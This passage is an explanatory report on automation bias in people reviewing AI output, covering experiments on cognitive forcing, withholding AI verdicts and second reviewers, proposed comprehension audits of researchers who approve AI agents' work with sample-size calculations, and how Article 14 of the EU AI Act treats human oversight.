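Bad advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 points in the ordinary designs, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. This is a large effect, but people would still have done much better on these questions without AI.

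Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A verifier that is wrong in 0.2% of cases is far below that threshold. Forcing could still be worthwhile, since wrongly doubting a sound result may waste an hour while accepting a bad one wastes months.

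Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. On average, they did not trust or like these designs significantly less, but people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review tools by user satisfaction could easily choose ones that encourage deference.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking made the complete substitution correctly 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But with forcing, both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove. None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging first works better than a short wait.

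### What later tests of forcing found

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, an overview of language models' roles in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing may even worsen automation bias. The physicians who classified heart sounds also gained nothing from forming a view first.

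In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer only implied. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people accept the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment shows that answering first isn't enough to ensure appropriate reliance, but it can't show how much answering first helped.

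*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to approving an AI agent's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced from that plan. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and a third had to do both.

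People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest bad plans, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no exercise. The study nevertheless concludes that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. But in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct verdict were 55% lower with the assumptions exercise than with none. The two analyses conflict, so the experiment gives little reason to adopt either exercise.

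The assumptions exercise had another weakness as a model for research review, because GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the list of assumptions that people chose from. An AI that overlooks an assumption when it plans a study may also leave it off the list.

The contrast with the meals experiment suggests a limit to all of these designs. Unaided people in that experiment identified the right ingredient in about half the cases where the AI would have been wrong, so they had good judgments that bad advice could displace. Forcing can protect such judgments, but it can't give them to someone who doesn't know what a null control is.

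Recording a verdict before seeing the pass report is useful even if it changes no one's mind, because it leaves a record, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. An organisation could look back at results that turned out to be wrong and count how many the reviewer had initially rejected. Many such rejections would mean she is deferring to the report, while none would mean the problem lies elsewhere.

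### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Another way to reduce deference is to withhold the AI's verdict. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people did best on hard sentences when they saw the AI's quotations without its conclusion. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, found something similar with calls about mental health crises. Some people received an instruction from a biased AI, such as to call the police, while others saw only its flag for a risk of violence.

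MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that the AI's instructions strongly influenced people. Adam and colleagues found that people were more likely to make unbiased decisions when the AI gave them flags instead. A flag still conveys the AI's opinion about the caller, but it leaves people to decide what to do.

For the wetland paper, a laboratory could show the reviewer that the numbers reproduce but hide the AI reviewer's opinion of the main claim. It could also put the control results next to the claim they are supposed to support, because people check more when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

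Warnings are easier to implement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting and concludes that warnings about AI bias and error made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The DeepMind participants, however, over-relied on the AI despite warnings. The difference may lie in what the warnings said, since telling people how a system tends to go wrong gives them something to look for.

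### Adding a second person

*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce and to follow its bad advice. A second person would help more if the two people's misses were independent. Students working alone in 1999 missed 41% of unannounced events, and two people who each missed 41% independently would both miss only about 17%.

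The same experiment tested training people about automation bias. The training reduced how often they followed bad advice, but not how many unannounced events they missed. Knowing about the bias may help when a machine gives questionable advice, because the advice itself is a cue to be careful, but there is no such cue when the machine gives no alert. A 2001 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews, and that neither training nor prompts to verify the automation helped.

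Later experiments tested directly for reduced effort. Dietlind Helene Cymek reported in 2018 that people checked an automated system less when a partner was also monitoring it. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

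Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard. The people who followed the robot seem to have looked in the right places, but less attentively. Logs of opened files and reading times could therefore look the same for an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one.

A second reviewer may help more if given a separate job. One reviewer could be responsible for checking whether the controls support the claim and the other for checking whether the claim fits earlier work, so that neither can assume the other has already covered her part. This design is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it.

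### Examining the people instead of the work

None of these remedies would help a reviewer who cannot tell whether the work is right. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to check whether they understand it.

The auditors follow a laboratory's experiments, code changes and planned releases, and choose contributions to examine. A contribution is a piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new training method, and can include hundreds of pull requests. The auditors choose some contributions at random, and others because the work is important or people seem to have reviewed it lightly. They study the records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to fill gaps in their knowledge.

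The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The researchers explain what they did, why they did it, how it can fail and what they made of unexpected results. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer for each important aspect.

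The auditors then grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap means failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the laboratory may have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

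The standard is strictest for the design of the system, its code and the process that produced it. For findings and their analysis, the team needs only "good familiarity". Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgment is not a failure of comprehension, so the audit tests whether researchers understood the work well enough to judge it, not whether they judged it correctly. A researcher who had no idea what the shuffled embeddings were for should fail, but one who could explain them perfectly and wrongly thought they didn't undermine the abstract might pass with a recommendation.

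### How many audits are enough

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a laboratory needs to find at least one failure. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability d, the laboratory needs

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ d.

Solving for n gives

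n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f).

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the laboratory wants a 99% chance of finding one, the formula gives 16.008, which rounds up to 17 audits.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits can reveal a widespread problem, but they can't show that there is no problem. Even if all 17 teams pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail.

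The calculation assumes that the auditors choose at random from the whole laboratory. In a laboratory with 12 teams where all the failures are in three of them, 17 audits confined to three randomly chosen teams would have only a 62% chance of including a team with failures. It also assumes that an audit always recognises a lack of understanding. If half of the teams that should fail convince the auditors that they do understand, the laboratory needs 35 audits instead of 17.

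Sampling works here because poor understanding may be common, but it is impractical for finding individual silent errors. At two errors per 1,000 results, by the same formula, a reviewer would have to carefully reread about 2,300 results for a 99% chance of finding even one.

### Cost, rehearsed answers and the missing trial

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used comprehension audits in practice. They propose a trial of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven laboratory hours per audit, excluding the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access.

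This would take more of researchers' time outside the meetings than in them, because they would have to understand their agents' work well enough to explain it before approving it. A laboratory that now merges several times as much code per person as it did two years ago could lose much of that added speed. A failed audit could also delay a release worth a lot of money, so the laboratory would have a strong reason to want lenient auditors, especially if it pays them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but neither has agreed to let them test its staff's understanding.

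Researchers might also rehearse, either by studying the work as soon as they hear about the meeting or by learning over several audits what the auditors tend to ask. To counter this, auditors give short notice, can depart from their agenda to follow up a suspiciously smooth answer, and look for notes from the time of the approval. A researcher who crams successfully will understand the work by the time of the meeting, which may help the laboratory fix it later, but other people relied on an approval she gave before she understood it.

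Honest people can also mislead an auditor. In the 1998 study of pilots, many "remembered" warning signs that had not been there when they described their decisions afterwards. A researcher might likewise be sure that she had considered the controls when she had not.

The proposed trial would have no binding consequences and would measure outcomes such as whether two auditors agree, but auditors could agree because the same fluent answer fooled them both. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the trial found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect the gaps. The trial could address this by including some people who had never worked on the contribution and had studied it for only two days. If auditors couldn't distinguish them from the real team, the audits would not measure what people understood at the time of approval.

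### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of the system.

Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest demand. The training experiments suggest that people who know about the bias may follow bad advice less often but still miss problems the machine doesn't flag. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to test whether they notice errors. Bodkin and colleagues add that it doesn't specify how much overseers have to understand.

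The law goes further for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because crews gained little from monitoring together.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

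Even then, Article 14 will rarely apply to research inside an AI laboratory. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't cover research and development on an AI system before its release. A laboratory that uses a commercial model for its research may fall outside the first exemption, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI research. A company can therefore let one AI check another's experiments, and have a person approve the results without reading them, without breaching Article 14.

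The article could, however, apply to one of the remedies. The list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance. If a laboratory in the EU used AI to score how attentively its reviewers read, that system would probably need human oversight.
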